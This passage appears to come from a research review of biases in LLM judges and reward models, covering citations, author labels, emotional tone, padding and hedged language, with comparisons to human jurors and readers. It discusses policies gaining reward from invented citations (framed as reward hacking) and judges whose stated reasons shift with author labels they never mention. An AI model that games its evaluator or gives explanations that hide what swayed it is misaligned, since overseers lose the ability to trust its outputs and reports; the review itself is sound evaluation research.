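The 2026 judges hardly react to the order of the answers or to the name of a famous model, two of the best-known weaknesses of earlier judges. They react to citations and tone at least as strongly as earlier judges did, but the table doesn't show in which direction. Adding an invented citation to the worse answer changed about as many verdicts for GPT-3.5 Turbo as for a typical 2026 judge, but it made GPT-3.5 Turbo 12 percentage points more likely to choose that answer and the typical 2026 judge 22 points less likely.

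That distrust helps or hurts accuracy depending on which answer has the citation. The typical 2026 judge chose the better answer 67% of the time without any citations, 89% when the worse answer had one, and 31% when the better answer had one. The range was wider for GPT-6.1 Sol, from 94% to 27%.

Padding shows a similar reversal. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded it, while the 2026 judges marked it down. When the better answer contained redundant phrases, the 2026 judges' typical accuracy fell from 97% to 85%. The prompt told every judge to ignore length, but redundancy also makes an answer less clear, so marking it down may be reasonable. Their distrust of citations may be reasonable too, since one citation attributed a remark about a bird leaving its nest to Nelson Mandela.

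Emotional tone had the largest effect. GPT-4-Turbo rewrote answers in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful voice while keeping their conclusions. The typical 2026 judge chose the better answer 97% of the time before any rewriting, but 30% of the time when that answer had an emotional tone. Cheerful rewrites of the better answer reversed 44% of verdicts, and each of the other tones reversed 75 to 80%. Rewriting the worse answer made almost no difference, since the judges were already rejecting it.

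Both answers in each pair were meant to be correct, so these figures are weak evidence about whether emotion can get a false answer accepted. The better answer was only clearer and more coherent, and an emotional rewrite can undo that advantage. Some rewrites reversed almost every judge's verdict and others almost none, so part of the effect probably comes from how the rewriting changed particular answers. Human verdicts on the same rewrites would help to separate the effect of emotional tone from the effect of lost clarity and coherence, but the study has none.

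### Arguments that changed people's minds

Chen and colleagues did have human verdicts, which came from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion with their reasons and invite others to challenge it. When a reply changes the poster's mind, the poster marks it with a delta. The researchers made 3,016 pairs of replies from 2,262 posts. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one had earned a delta. The researchers left out replies that earned their delta only after further discussion, so that each success came from a single argument.

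Eight models then judged each reply separately. In the main condition, they played the original poster and decided whether the reply had changed their view. Their verdicts matched the posters' 54 to 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, since half the replies had succeeded. Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. The models agreed with one another considerably more than with the posters.

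GLM-4.7 and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite had similar error rates, but GLM-4.7 mostly erred by rejecting replies that had worked, and Gemini by accepting replies that had not. These tendencies depend heavily on how the researcher frames the question. When the models instead predicted the poster's reaction as outside observers, all eight became more resistant, and Gemini's pattern of errors reversed.

Chen and colleagues fitted one regression to the posters' verdicts and another to the models' to find out which features went with persuasion. An odds ratio above 1 means a feature made success more likely with the other measured features held constant, and a ratio below 1 means it made success less likely.

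| Feature of the reply | Odds ratio, people | Odds ratio, models |
|---|---|---|
| Greater length | 1.46 | 1.36 |
| Links to outside sources | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| Novelty (less vocabulary shared with the post) | 1.15 | 0.91 |
| Assertive wording | 1.07 | 1.01 |
| Formatting, such as bullet points | 1.06 | 1.05 |

Length and links were associated with success for both people and models. The clearest difference was novelty: novel replies did better with people and worse with models. Assertive wording had a small positive association with persuading people and no reliable association with the models' verdicts. The estimates for formatting were nearly identical, though the models' was statistically significant and people's just missed significance. The models' regression could detect smaller effects because it pooled eight verdicts on every reply, so the difference in significance is no reason to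 think that formatting sways models more than people.

Chen and colleagues also had GPT-5.1 label each reply for logos (logic), pathos (emotion) and ethos (credibility). Replies that relied on emotion alone changed the poster's mind 42% of the time, but the models accepted only 24% of them on average. This is the largest gap they report, but it rests on about 60 of the 6,032 replies. Replies that relied on credibility alone did equally poorly with posters and models, but there were only about a dozen of them.

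The more common combination of all three appeals persuaded 57% of posters, and persuaded models 66% of the time. The researchers take results like this as evidence that models give credibility too much weight. But these are raw success rates, and some of the models accepted arguments too readily in general. Links, the most concrete sign of credibility in the regression, had slightly less effect on models than on people. The ethos label also covered personal experience, so it isn't a measure of deference to experts or citations.

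The larger limitation is that nobody held the content of the replies fixed. A long reply usually contains more arguments than a short one, and someone who links to sources may know more about the subject. We therefore can't infer the effect of padding from the odds ratio for length. The human verdicts are also imperfect, because a first reply counted as a failure if the poster found it convincing only after a further exchange.

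The task also differs from judging. The models had to predict how a particular stranger would react, without knowing the person's background or values. A model could recognise a sound argument and still correctly predict that it would not persuade that person. Low agreement with the posters is therefore a sign that models are poor stand-ins for them, but it is only indirect evidence about how models grade answers.

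### Where the rankings agree and why they differ

Emotional appeals do poorly in all four studies. Appeals to pity lowered the scores of wrong solutions, scornful wording did not help, clear answers lost most of their wins when written in an emotional tone, and emotional replies seemed less persuasive to models than to people. This partly supports the view that models and people have different weaknesses. If that view were fully right, emotion would hardly affect models, but the 2026 judges reacted strongly to it, choosing the other answer.

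Much of the disagreement about appeals to authority comes from differences between the judge models. Hwang and colleagues and Lukassen and colleagues both tested versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, and got similar results on different tasks. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave higher scores to solutions that an expert had supposedly checked and chose answers with invented citations more often. GPT-4o scored those solutions lower and chose those answers less often. An average over such judges depends mostly on how many old models it includes. The five 2026 judges all marked citations down, so the finding that LLM judges favor citations no longer holds for invented ones.

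Results also conflict for claims of majority support. These claims lowered GPT-4o's scores for maths solutions and Llama-3.1-8B's scores for general answers, but moved the 2026 judges about 7 percentage points towards the answer the claim favored. The claim was part of the answer in the first two cases, but in the third it came after both answers, as if from the prompt's writer. This placement may explain the difference, since a judge might reasonably discount an author's boast but give some weight to information from the person who set the task. None of the studies tested this by moving the claim while keeping the judge and the answers the same.

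A cue's rank can also depend on whether judges score answers or compare them, and it can be near the bottom in one format and at the top in the other. Scornful wording lowered an answer's score by only 0.07 points with Llama-3.1-8B, while an emotional tone reversed most verdicts when the 2026 judges compared answers. The judges and the rewrites differed, but the format probably contributed. A slight loss of clarity may not change a whole-number score but may still make an answer lose to another of nearly equal quality.

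The studies of length measured different things. The longer replies on ChangeMyView probably contained more argument, while the padded answers in the other experiments contained only more words. The content-over-cues view predicts both results, that the longer replies succeeded and that judges were indifferent to padding or disliked it. The small effects of most favorable cues also fit that view. The unfavorable notes do not, because a bare remark that reviewers disliked an answer contained no argument but lowered one judge's score by more than a point and a half.

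The most successful favorable cues have received the least testing. Reciprocity, which stresses the author's effort, raised scores in 23 of 24 cases, and a note about careful revision was the only favorable cue that clearly raised Llama-3.1-8B's scores. Both are claims that the author took care, which is often true of good work but takes no effort to claim. Only one of the four studies tested consistency, the strongest technique on wrong maths solutions. Lukassen and colleagues tested none of these cues, so it is unknown whether these cues still raise scores from the judges of 2026.

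## Appeals to authority and the use of citations

An answer can seem authoritative because of who wrote it, who vouches for it, or which sources it cites. An LLM judge usually cannot find out who wrote or approved an answer, but with a search tool it can look up a citation and read the source. A policy can fill its answers with citations and claims of approval, whereas author labels usually come from whoever writes the judge's prompt, who can leave them out.

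### Who wrote the answer

Marioriyad and colleagues tested author labels on 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of creative texts. Sentences after each pair attributed the texts to a human, an LLM or an unknown source. For factual questions, the labels also included a human expert in the field. Swapping the "expert" and "unknown" labels moved GPT-4o's choices by 18 percentage points towards the answer labelled "expert". With "human" in place of "expert", the shift was 7 points. Because the swap changes both labels, the 18 points combine any bonus for the expert with any penalty for the unknown author. The result comes from one model and 100 questions. *The Silent Judge* gives the same figure and appears to be an earlier version of the study.

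Labels mattered more for stories than for factual questions. Swapping the "human" and "LLM" labels moved GPT-4o's choices by 6 points on factual questions, which could be chance in a sample of 100, and by 16 points on stories. Across the six judges, the shift towards the human label on stories ranged from 7 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 45 for Gemma 3 27B.

The judges almost never mentioned the author label in their written reasons. GPT-4o never did, and no judge did in more than 2% of cases. For labels giving the author's education or ethnicity, the frequency of mentions did not match the size of the effect. When judging stories, Qwen3-235B favored the "educated" author by 74 points but mentioned education in only 13% of its reasons. On factual questions, it mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% of its reasons, although swapping that label changed its choices by a net 3 points. A developer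 who searched the explanations for signs of bias would therefore miss the large effect of education and flag the negligible effect of ethnicity.

*The Human-Authorship Halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2026) compared how 556 people and 13 models judged the same texts with the same authorship labels. Some of the texts came from *Exercises in Style*, in which the French writer Raymond Queneau retells one trivial incident on a bus in 99 styles. GPT-4 wrote its own versions for 30 of those styles, and the people and models chose which text better matched each style. Some saw no labels, some saw correct labels, and some saw the labels swapped, so that GPT-4's text appeared under Queneau's name.

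| Labels | People who chose GPT-4's text | Models that chose GPT-4's text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

The difference between swapped and correct labels was 13.7 points for people and 34.3 for models. Cohen's $h$ expresses such differences on a scale with the same rule of thumb as $d$:

$$h = 2\arcsin\sqrt{p_1} - 2\arcsin\sqrt{p_2}$$

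This gives 0.28 for people, a small effect, and 0.70 for models, a medium to large one. All 13 models showed a stronger effect than the average person, from 0.40 for Llama 4 Maverick to 1.50 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The models' preference was about as strong when the labels read only "Human-authored" and "AI-authored", so Queneau's fame does not explain it.

The results for lipograms, texts that avoid a chosen letter, suggest why the models were easier to sway. GPT-4's lipogram was meant to avoid "e" but contained nine of them. Models chose it 29% of the time with correct labels and 64% of the time under Queneau's name, while the rate for people fell from 39% to 18%. Each figure is based on fewer than 40 choices, but the pattern fits the dual-process account. People can see a stray "e", whereas language models process text in chunks of several letters and are poor at checking spelling, so the models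 had less evidence to weigh against the label.

Haverals and Martin also found that the models changed their arguments to suit the label. In a second experiment, with texts by 14 models, swapping the labels reversed the judge's choice in about a third of 5,846 comparisons. In 96% of those reversals, at least one argument also switched sides. For example, judges praised the phonetic spelling in Queneau's Cockney version as authentic when the labels were correct, but Claude Sonnet 4 called the same text "nearly incomprehensible" when they were swapped. Such an explanation is worse than one that merely leaves out the label, because a reviewer will find a sensible point about the text and have no reason to suspect that the label influenced it.

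Famous names can sway professionals just as strongly. In a 2022 field experiment, *Nobel and Novice*, Jürgen Huber and colleagues invited more than 3,300 researchers to review a finance paper that a Nobel laureate had written with a little-known colleague. Among reviewers who saw only the laureate's name, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 65% of those who saw only the colleague's name. By the formula above, the difference between the two names is an effect of about 0.9, larger than the models' 0.70. However, a laureate's name is a much stronger cue than the word "human", and it carries information about the author's past work. Reviewers also chose whether to take part, and more agreed when they saw the laureate's name.

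People defer to scientists even when a statement has no content to evaluate. In 2022, Suzanne Hoogeveen and colleagues showed 10,195 people in 24 countries meaningless statements attributed to either a scientist or a spiritual guru. In every country, people found the scientist more credible. The effect was weaker among religious participants, so authority depends partly on the audience. No comparable experiment has given a model meaningless statements attributed to a scientist. That would test deference more cleanly than asking the model to choose between two reasonable texts.

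### Who vouches for it

*Complex Scientific Testimony*, published in 1996 by Joel Cooper, Elizabeth Bennett and Holly Sukel, reports the best-known test of how much an expert witness's credentials matter. Mock jurors watched a video of a trial about whether industrial chemicals called PCBs had caused a plaintiff's illness. The experimenters varied the expert's credentials and the complexity of the testimony. Strong credentials made the expert more persuasive only when the testimony was highly complex. When jurors could follow the testimony, they relied mainly on what the expert said.

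Credentials can also become less persuasive if the expert seems to have a motive. In 2000, Cooper and Neuhaus described a "hired gun" effect, in which mock jurors neither liked nor believed experts who earned high fees and testified often. GPT-4o judged solutions slightly less favorably when they included a claim that an expert had checked them. This is loosely similar, since an author who wants a good mark has an obvious reason to make such a claim.

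An endorsement from an apparently neutral source is harder to dismiss. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested this with RFCs, the numbered documents that define internet standards. New RFCs often replace old ones, so an answer can cite a genuine RFC that is no longer in force. Four judges checked such answers with the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents. The researchers had removed any sentence in the abstracts that stated the replacement, but a careful reader could usually infer it.

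In some runs, the prompt also included a line from an official-looking record of which documents were in force. The researchers had deleted half the replacements from this record, so it wrongly listed the RFCs they replaced as current. The deletions affected 24 outdated citations, and the table shows how many of these each judge caught.

| Judge | With the texts only | With the faulty record added |
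|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

The judges could detect most of these errors but stopped doing so when the faulty record contradicted them. They made no comment on most of the answers they missed. Cooper and colleagues' jurors, by contrast, relied on credentials when they could not follow the evidence. The comparison is loose, since nobody gave the faulty record to human checkers, and people also trust official registers.

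Trusting a register is usually sensible as well. With a correct register, the judges caught nearly every outdated citation. Without one, they sometimes wrongly flagged an RFC as outdated when a later document had amended but not replaced it. In every such case, the two documents had almost identical titles, so part of the judges' success with the texts alone may have come from matching titles.

How the record was presented made a large difference. Replacing "in force" with the accurate "no replacement recorded" did not help. Calling the line an unverified note, or warning that the record was incomplete, restored most of the lost catches for Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude, but Gemma regained at most 5 of the 13 it had lost. False alarms also returned wherever the catches did.

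LLM judges do not always defer to information in the prompt. Shah and colleagues cite one study in which judges shifted their scores towards earlier ones shown in the prompt, even when told to disregard them, and another in which judges often ignored a wrong reference answer. A judge with relevant knowledge may more readily reject a wrong solution than a wrong entry in a register.

### What it cites

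Early evidence suggested that citations had little effect on how convincing models found a text. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, gave models two passages from web pages that supported opposite answers to a contested question, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They counted how often the model's answer agreed with each passage, then edited the passages to see what changed. Adding scientific references had no effect or made a passage slightly less convincing. Adding a prefix stating that the text was about the question made it considerably more convincing, although the prefix contained no evidence.

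Those models, which included GPT-4 and Llama 2, are now old, and they were answering questions instead of grading answers. But the finding that relevance mattered more than references has held up well in later tests of citation checking.

More recent models do react to citations, but often by becoming more sceptical. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar, 2026) presented seven models with true and false claims about general knowledge, science, law and medicine. Each claim appeared alone, with a citation of a real publication, or with an invented citation. Another model with access to the correct labels marked the responses as right or wrong.

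Citations of either kind raised every model's error rate when averaged over true and false claims. The increase was largest when an invented citation accompanied a true claim, at 3 points for DeepSeek V3.2, 15 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 20 for GPT 5.4 mini and 22 for Llama 3.1 8B.

Khurana and colleagues attribute these errors to the pressure of authority, but that explanation does not fit all the models. A model that deferred to citations would accept more false claims when they came with one. Invented citations instead made Llama, Claude and GPT 5.4 mini more accurate on false claims and less accurate on true ones, so these models seem to have treated a citation as a reason for doubt. Two Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini made more errors on both kinds of claim, so deference could still explain their errors on false claims.

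Doubting the citations may also have been reasonable, because half came from a different field than the claim, and the "real" ones for general knowledge came from publications about science, law or medicine. A medical paper cited for a fact about a film should make a reader suspicious even if the paper exists. The experiment therefore can't show how models respond to a genuine source that supports the claim.

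The prestige of the cited journal made almost no difference. Error rates varied by 0.5 to 3.7 points across four tiers of invented citations, with no consistent advantage for famous journals. The citation's wording appeared to matter more. Opening with "According to" and the source was one of the two most damaging formats for five of the seven models, while giving only an author's name and a year was the least damaging for six.

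Llama, Claude and GPT 5.4 mini were sceptical, like the 2026 judges that marked down answers with invented citations. The two experiments used different tasks and mostly different models, so the wording of one prompt can't fully explain the agreement.

People, by contrast, tend to reward citations. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes from users who compared two answers from models with web search. They fitted a Bradley-Terry model, which estimates an answer's chance of winning from how it differs from its rival. They found that answers with more citations won more often, even after adjusting for features such as length.

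For about 800 conversations, the researchers had a language model check whether each cited page supported the claim next to it. On the study's standardised scale, one more unit of supporting citations went with about 33% higher odds of winning (coefficient 0.285), and one more unit of irrelevant citations with about 31% higher odds (0.273). Users seem to have noticed that an answer had sources without noticing whether the sources supported its claims.

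These are only correlations, because nobody added or removed citations to test their effect. A model that searched more widely may have produced both more irrelevant links and a more useful answer. Answers that cited Wikipedia did slightly worse with users, perhaps because those asking about recent events wanted more up-to-date sources.

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) showed people a chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations, some relevant and some chosen at random. Citations raised trust even when they were random, which makes a causal effect of citations more plausible. People who checked the citations trusted the answers less. When they checked random ones, their trust was not detectably different from their trust in answers without citations.

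Checking the sources may not have caused the drop in trust, since people who already doubted an answer had more reason to check. But the result fits the idea that citations increase trust mainly among readers who don't open them.

### How the three views fare

Author labels sway both people and models, as we would expect if the two share weaknesses. If their weaknesses differ, the effect should be stronger in models, and Haverals and Martin found that it was, in the only experiment here that gave both the same texts and labels. The experiment concerned literary style, where there is no correct answer, and the models dated from 2025 or earlier. The effect may have shrunk since then, because the 2026 judges hardly react to the name of a famous model, but nobody has tested them with "expert" or "human" labels.

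Author labels are the strongest evidence against the content-over-cues view, since they moved the models' choices by 34 points. Some evidence does suggest that labels act as tiebreakers. The models had no overall preference between Queneau and GPT-4 without labels, and in Marioriyad and colleagues' experiment labels mattered more for stories than for factual answers. But tiebreaking doesn't explain the result with the faulty record, where the judges had good evidence of an error and disregarded it.

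People and recent models seem to react to citations in opposite ways, which none of the three views predicted. The contrast may be smaller than it looks, because most users in Search Arena saw links to real web pages, while the models that reacted negatively saw references that were invented or had little to do with the claim. On the Reddit debating forum, where people linked to real pages, links were associated with success for both human readers and models. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) mentions an earlier comparison of human and LLM judges that found vulnerability to authority cues, but it does little to settle the point because it does not give the size of the effect for either.

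The missing experiment would attach three kinds of source to the same answer: one that supports it, one that exists but is irrelevant, and one that is invented. Current LLM judges and separate groups of people would then score each version. If the LLM judges rewarded only the supporting source, their current tendency to penalise invented citations would look like good judgement. If they lowered their scores for all three, that tendency would be part of a bias against citations.

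### Whether checking citations solves the problem

Invented citations are common enough that some check is necessary. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions to twelve open models. The finetuned models included an invented citation in 34% of answers when the prompt only asked the question, and in 74% when it also asked for at least two citations. Asking for a longer answer without mentioning sources produced a rate of 45%, so length explains only part of the increase to 74%. The models were fairly small and had no web search, and the leading models of 2026 probably invent fewer citations. But a judge that rewards citations without checking them would encourage models to invent them.

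Confirming that a source exists is difficult. Naboulsi's program looked up each citation in databases of research papers and court decisions, and its verdicts matched a person's on only 46% of a hand-checked sample. A source missing from the databases may be invented or just obscure. The program also accepted some fake citations. Adding a language model that could search the web corrected many of these errors, but this meant relying on another LLM judge.

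Checking that a cited source exists cannot catch citations of real sources that do not support the claim. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) measured how well models catch these in American legal writing, where lawyers cite a specific page of an earlier case. Verma changed some citations to a different case and others to a different page of the same case. Fourteen model configurations then read the cited text and decided whether it supported the claim.

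The models caught 93 to 100% of the citations that pointed to an unrelated case. When only the page number was wrong, they caught 37 to 61% of the errors in court opinions and 52 to 83% in lawyers' briefs. The newest models did not always do best. Claude Opus 4.6 caught the fewest wrong page numbers in court opinions, though it also raised the fewest false alarms.

The errors that got through were mostly on the right topic. In one example, a brief quotation about reading statements in context was cited to a page about competition among casinos in Atlantic City. The quotation and the page came from the same case, and GPT-5 accepted the citation and attributed to the page a sentence that was not there. In about two-thirds of the GPT-5 misses that Verma examined, the model similarly said that the page "expressly" or "explicitly" supported the claim. Wan and colleagues found in 2024 that relevance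 swayed models more than the quality of the evidence, and here the same tendency weakens the check that should catch bad citations.

Trained people may do better. Three legal analysts who did not know which citations had been altered agreed with the intended labels 84 to 88% of the time, and agreement stayed high across the different kinds of alteration. However, they labelled only 23 citations from each of the two collections, which is too few to establish how large any advantage is.

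A stricter prompt included instructions to look for quoted words on the page and not to accept a source merely because it was on topic. With this prompt, every model caught more wrong pages, with gains of 10 to 28 points on court opinions and 7 to 36 on briefs. The models also flagged more valid citations as wrong, raising false alarms by 1 to 25 points.

With the standard prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 83% of wrong pages in briefs and wrongly flagged 12% of valid citations. Suppose it checked a set of briefs with 100 citations, 20 of which point to the wrong page. At those rates, it would pass about 3 bad citations and 70 good ones, so the share of bad citations would fall from 20% in the original set to about 5% among those that passed. It would also flag about 10 valid citations. If the judge's score were used as a training reward, the policy would sometimes lose reward for citing correctly,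 and it would still gain reward from a citation that was on topic but did not support the claim.

If a citation-checking tool reports that a source exists, a judge may also treat that as proof that the source supports the claim, just as the judges in Shah and colleagues' experiment treated a gap in the record as proof that a document was current. A tool that reports exactly what it has confirmed and includes the relevant passage for the judge to read reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it. Author labels don't require a checking tool, since a developer can delete them before the judge sees the answer.

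## Confident and hedged language

An answer's confidence is part of its wording, unlike an author label, and can be useful evidence of whether the answer is correct. A speaker is well calibrated when their stated confidence matches their accuracy, so that about 80% of the claims they make with 80% confidence are true. When such a speaker hedges with "I think" or "I'm not sure", that is a good reason to doubt the claim. If a speaker sounds certain about everything, their confidence doesn't help a judge tell which claims are wrong.

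How well an eyewitness's confidence indicates accuracy depends on when the witness expresses it. Wixted and Wells (2017) argue that courts are wrong to disregard it altogether. If the police run a line-up properly, a highly confident identification is usually accurate, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Eyewitness Confidence Can Predict Accuracy of Identifications, Researchers Find*. An identification made with low confidence has a high risk of error however the police run the line-up. But confidence at trial does not indicate accuracy, according to *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy*, because many things can change it after the first identification.

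*Insightful or wishful* (2010) found that lawyers were overconfident when they predicted the outcomes of their cases, and that those with more years of practice were no better calibrated.

Language models also tend to be overconfident. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a study in which models reported an average confidence of 94%, regardless of how good their explanations were. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), debating models put their own chance of winning at about 73% on average, although two opponents' true chances can average at most 50%. A confident tone is therefore weak evidence that a typical model is right.

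### How LLM judges react to hedges

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced EMBER, a benchmark that tests whether expressions of certainty and uncertainty change a judge's verdict. Its larger part contains 2,000 answers to factual questions, written by GPT-4 and Microsoft's New Bing. GPT-4o added phrases to these answers from lists of the 20 hedges and 20 expressions of certainty that language models use most often. Human annotators then checked the results and corrected unnatural wording. Five LLM judges saw the question, a reference answer and one version of the answer, and decided whether it was correct.

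The table shows the percentage of GPT-4's 844 correct answers that each judge accepted.

| Judge | Plain | With an expression of certainty | With a hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0 | 90.1 | 47.8 |
| GPT-4o | 92.7 | 91.2 | 73.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6 | 77.9 | 77.4 |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8 | 94.4 | 91.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5 | 86.5 | 88.5 |

The judges had a reference answer, so they did not need to use hedges to judge whether an answer was correct. Yet when a hedge was added, GPT-4o rejected about a fifth of the correct answers it had previously accepted. The share of wrong answers it accepted also fell, from 18% to 11%, and Llama-3-8B's fell from 53% to 13%. GPT-4 Turbo was the exception, accepting slightly more of both correct and wrong answers when they were hedged.

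The penalty is easier to understand when the hedge was strong. One answer began "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", which a judge could interpret as declining to answer. The penalty also depended on which system wrote the answer. GPT-4o's acceptance rate for correct answers was 19 points lower with hedges when GPT-4 wrote them, but only 7 points lower when New Bing did.

EMBER's other part contains 823 pairs of answers, one correct and one wrong, with no reference answer. Adding a hedge to the correct answer lowered every judge's accuracy, from 93% to 88% for GPT-4o and from 77% to 47% for Llama-3-8B. When both answers had a hedge, accuracy stayed within 4 points of its original level.

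Most judges in this experiment penalised doubt, but expressions of certainty did not make the wrong answers more convincing. All five judges chose a hedged correct answer more often when the wrong answer expressed certainty than when the wrong answer was plain. Clumsy wording, such as "5 seconds is very confidently the same as 5,000 milliseconds", may be part of the reason.

*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* tests a subtler change, rewriting the whole answer in a more assertive style. For 351 pairs of answers in its benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, Gemini 2.0 Flash made the better answer less assertive and the worse one more assertive. The researchers then measured how many of a judge's correct verdicts became wrong.

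| Judge | Correct verdicts that became wrong |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.9% |
| o4-mini | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 35.3% |
| Four models finetuned as judges | 26.3 to 68.4% |
| Two newer reward models (Skywork-Reward-V2) | 6.3 and 7.0% |
| Five other reward models | 18.6 to 28.1% |

These rates may be too low because the researchers started with 500 pairs and kept only those for which Gemini 2.5 Pro still preferred the better answer after the rewriting. This filter removed pairs in which the rewriting had damaged the better answer, but it would also have removed pairs in which the assertive tone swayed Gemini. The benchmark also changes both answers at once, so it cannot separate a penalty for doubt from a bonus for assertiveness.

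There is some evidence that LLM judges favor confident language. *Faithful or Fabricated?* had five small open models compare two summaries with the same content, one worded more assertively. The assertive wording raised the share of verdicts in that summary's favor by 4 to 11 percentage points. Asking the judges to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency did not reduce this effect, which was then 8 to 14 points.

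Confidence may matter more when the speaker also argues for the wrong answer. In *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Agarwal and Khanna (2025) had one model neutrally explain the right answer to a question while another defended a falsehood with complete confidence. For example, when asked whether sharks can get cancer, the second model answered "Absolutely not" and said their unique immune system protects them. A judge from the same model family then chose between the two answers.

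Each of five open models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, sometimes chose the falsehood. They usually reported less confidence in their wrong choices, but Phi-4, one of the two largest, often stayed confident. The experiment can't show how much the confident tone contributed, because the false arguments were also emotional and no model defended the falsehood in a neutral tone.

Hearing the opposing side seems to give a judge some protection against confident but wrong arguments. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), GPT-4o judged claims about Covid and climate change with advice from other models. Its accuracy dropped sharply when a single adviser argued confidently for the wrong side, but was steadier when two advisers argued opposite sides.

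### How people react to confidence

Slane and Dodson (2022), in *Eyewitness confidence and mock juror decisions of guilt*, combined 35 studies of how an eyewitness's confidence affects mock jurors. Confident witnesses were more persuasive, but the effects were fairly small (0.21 to 0.36 on a scale much like Cohen's $d$). The jurors gave confidence at trial about as much weight as confidence at the first identification, although only the latter is a good sign of accuracy.

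Jurors may also overlook useful signs of doubt. *Effects of jury warnings on perceptions of eyewitness credibility* (2025) found that jurors did not distinguish between witnesses who verbally expressed low confidence and those who expressed medium confidence. Warning jurors about the relationship between confidence and accuracy made no difference.

People adjust how much they believe a speaker when they learn that the speaker is poorly calibrated. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney et al., 2007) tested this with a trial transcript. According to *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error* (Jarrett, 2007), 48 students each read one of four versions. The key witness was either certain or unsure, and in half the versions turned out to be wrong about when a thief had left a room. Students found the certain witness more credible when there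 was no error, but the unsure witness more credible when there was one.

In a second experiment, 103 people read conflicting accounts of a car accident from a confident witness and an unsure one. They believed the confident witness at first, but found the unsure one more credible after learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney conclude that people treat confidence as a sign of accuracy only until they have evidence of how well the speaker's confidence matches the facts.

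An LLM judge usually scores each answer without seeing the same model's earlier mistakes, so a model that is confidently wrong on one question loses no credibility on the next. An experimenter could show judges a few of the model's past answers, marked right or wrong, to test whether they would use this information.

Very high confidence can also make a speaker less credible, even before anyone has exposed an error. *Expert witness confidence and juror personality* (2009) found that expert witnesses were most credible when they showed moderate confidence.

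*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) is the human study closest to what an LLM judge does. The researchers instructed models to answer either authoritatively or in a cautious, uncertain way, and asked paid annotators to look for errors. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

The annotators missed factual errors in general, but they missed more in the assertive answers and fewer in the cautious ones. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in answers written without any instruction about tone, although the researchers found fewer. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. The models wrote new answers for each tone, so this was not a clean perturbation test, but the researchers' own checks make it hard to attribute the result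 to real differences in accuracy.

### Whether the findings conflict

The two main comparisons of people and models seem to give opposite results. Chen and colleagues found that, on the Reddit debating forum, assertive wording was associated with slightly more success with people but not with models. In EMBER, hedges lowered approval from most models but had almost no effect on people.

The results for models are compatible because the two studies measured different things. Chen and colleagues counted definitive words such as "certainly" and "nothing", but not hedges. In EMBER, expressions of certainty did not generally raise models' approval either. A judge that penalises "I'm not sure" but gives no credit for "certainly" would produce both results.

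The results for people probably differ because EMBER's human judges had reference answers and the Reddit users did not. EMBER's judges graded 100 answers and were right 87.3% of the time on plain answers and 87.0% on hedged ones. Without a reference answer, the Reddit users had to judge factual claims themselves, which took Hosking and colleagues' annotators considerable effort. This explanation fits the dual-process account. However, EMBER's human sample was small, with three people grading each version, so it could have missed an effect of a few percentage points.

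The difference between grading an answer and predicting a change of mind may also matter. When Chen and colleagues asked models to predict the poster's reaction as outside observers instead of playing the poster, most measured features had effects closer to those for people. Definitive wording in the original post made people and models less likely to accept a reply. The models may therefore have treated such words as a sign of a stubborn poster, which is relevant to predicting a change of mind but not to grading an answer. But the results for models can be reconciled without this explanation, since the studies measured different wording. To test the explanation, an experimenter could add hedges to a set of replies and have the same models judge whether each reply is correct and whether it would change the poster's mind.

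Even when people and GPT-4o both had reference answers, hedges affected GPT-4o's judgments but not people's. The shared-weaknesses view does not predict this difference, and neither does the different-weaknesses view, which predicted that tone would hardly affect models. The content-over-cues view fits GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-3-70B fairly well in this task, but not GPT-4o.

### The cost for honesty

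A judge's penalty for hedges can outweigh a real difference in quality. EMBER had Llama-3-70B compare answers from a stronger and a weaker GPT model. The stronger model won 58.6% of comparisons when neither model hedged, but only 22.8% when its answers contained hedges. When the same judge had reference answers, hedges reduced the share of correct answers it accepted by only 3 percentage points, so a test with reference answers can greatly understate the problem.

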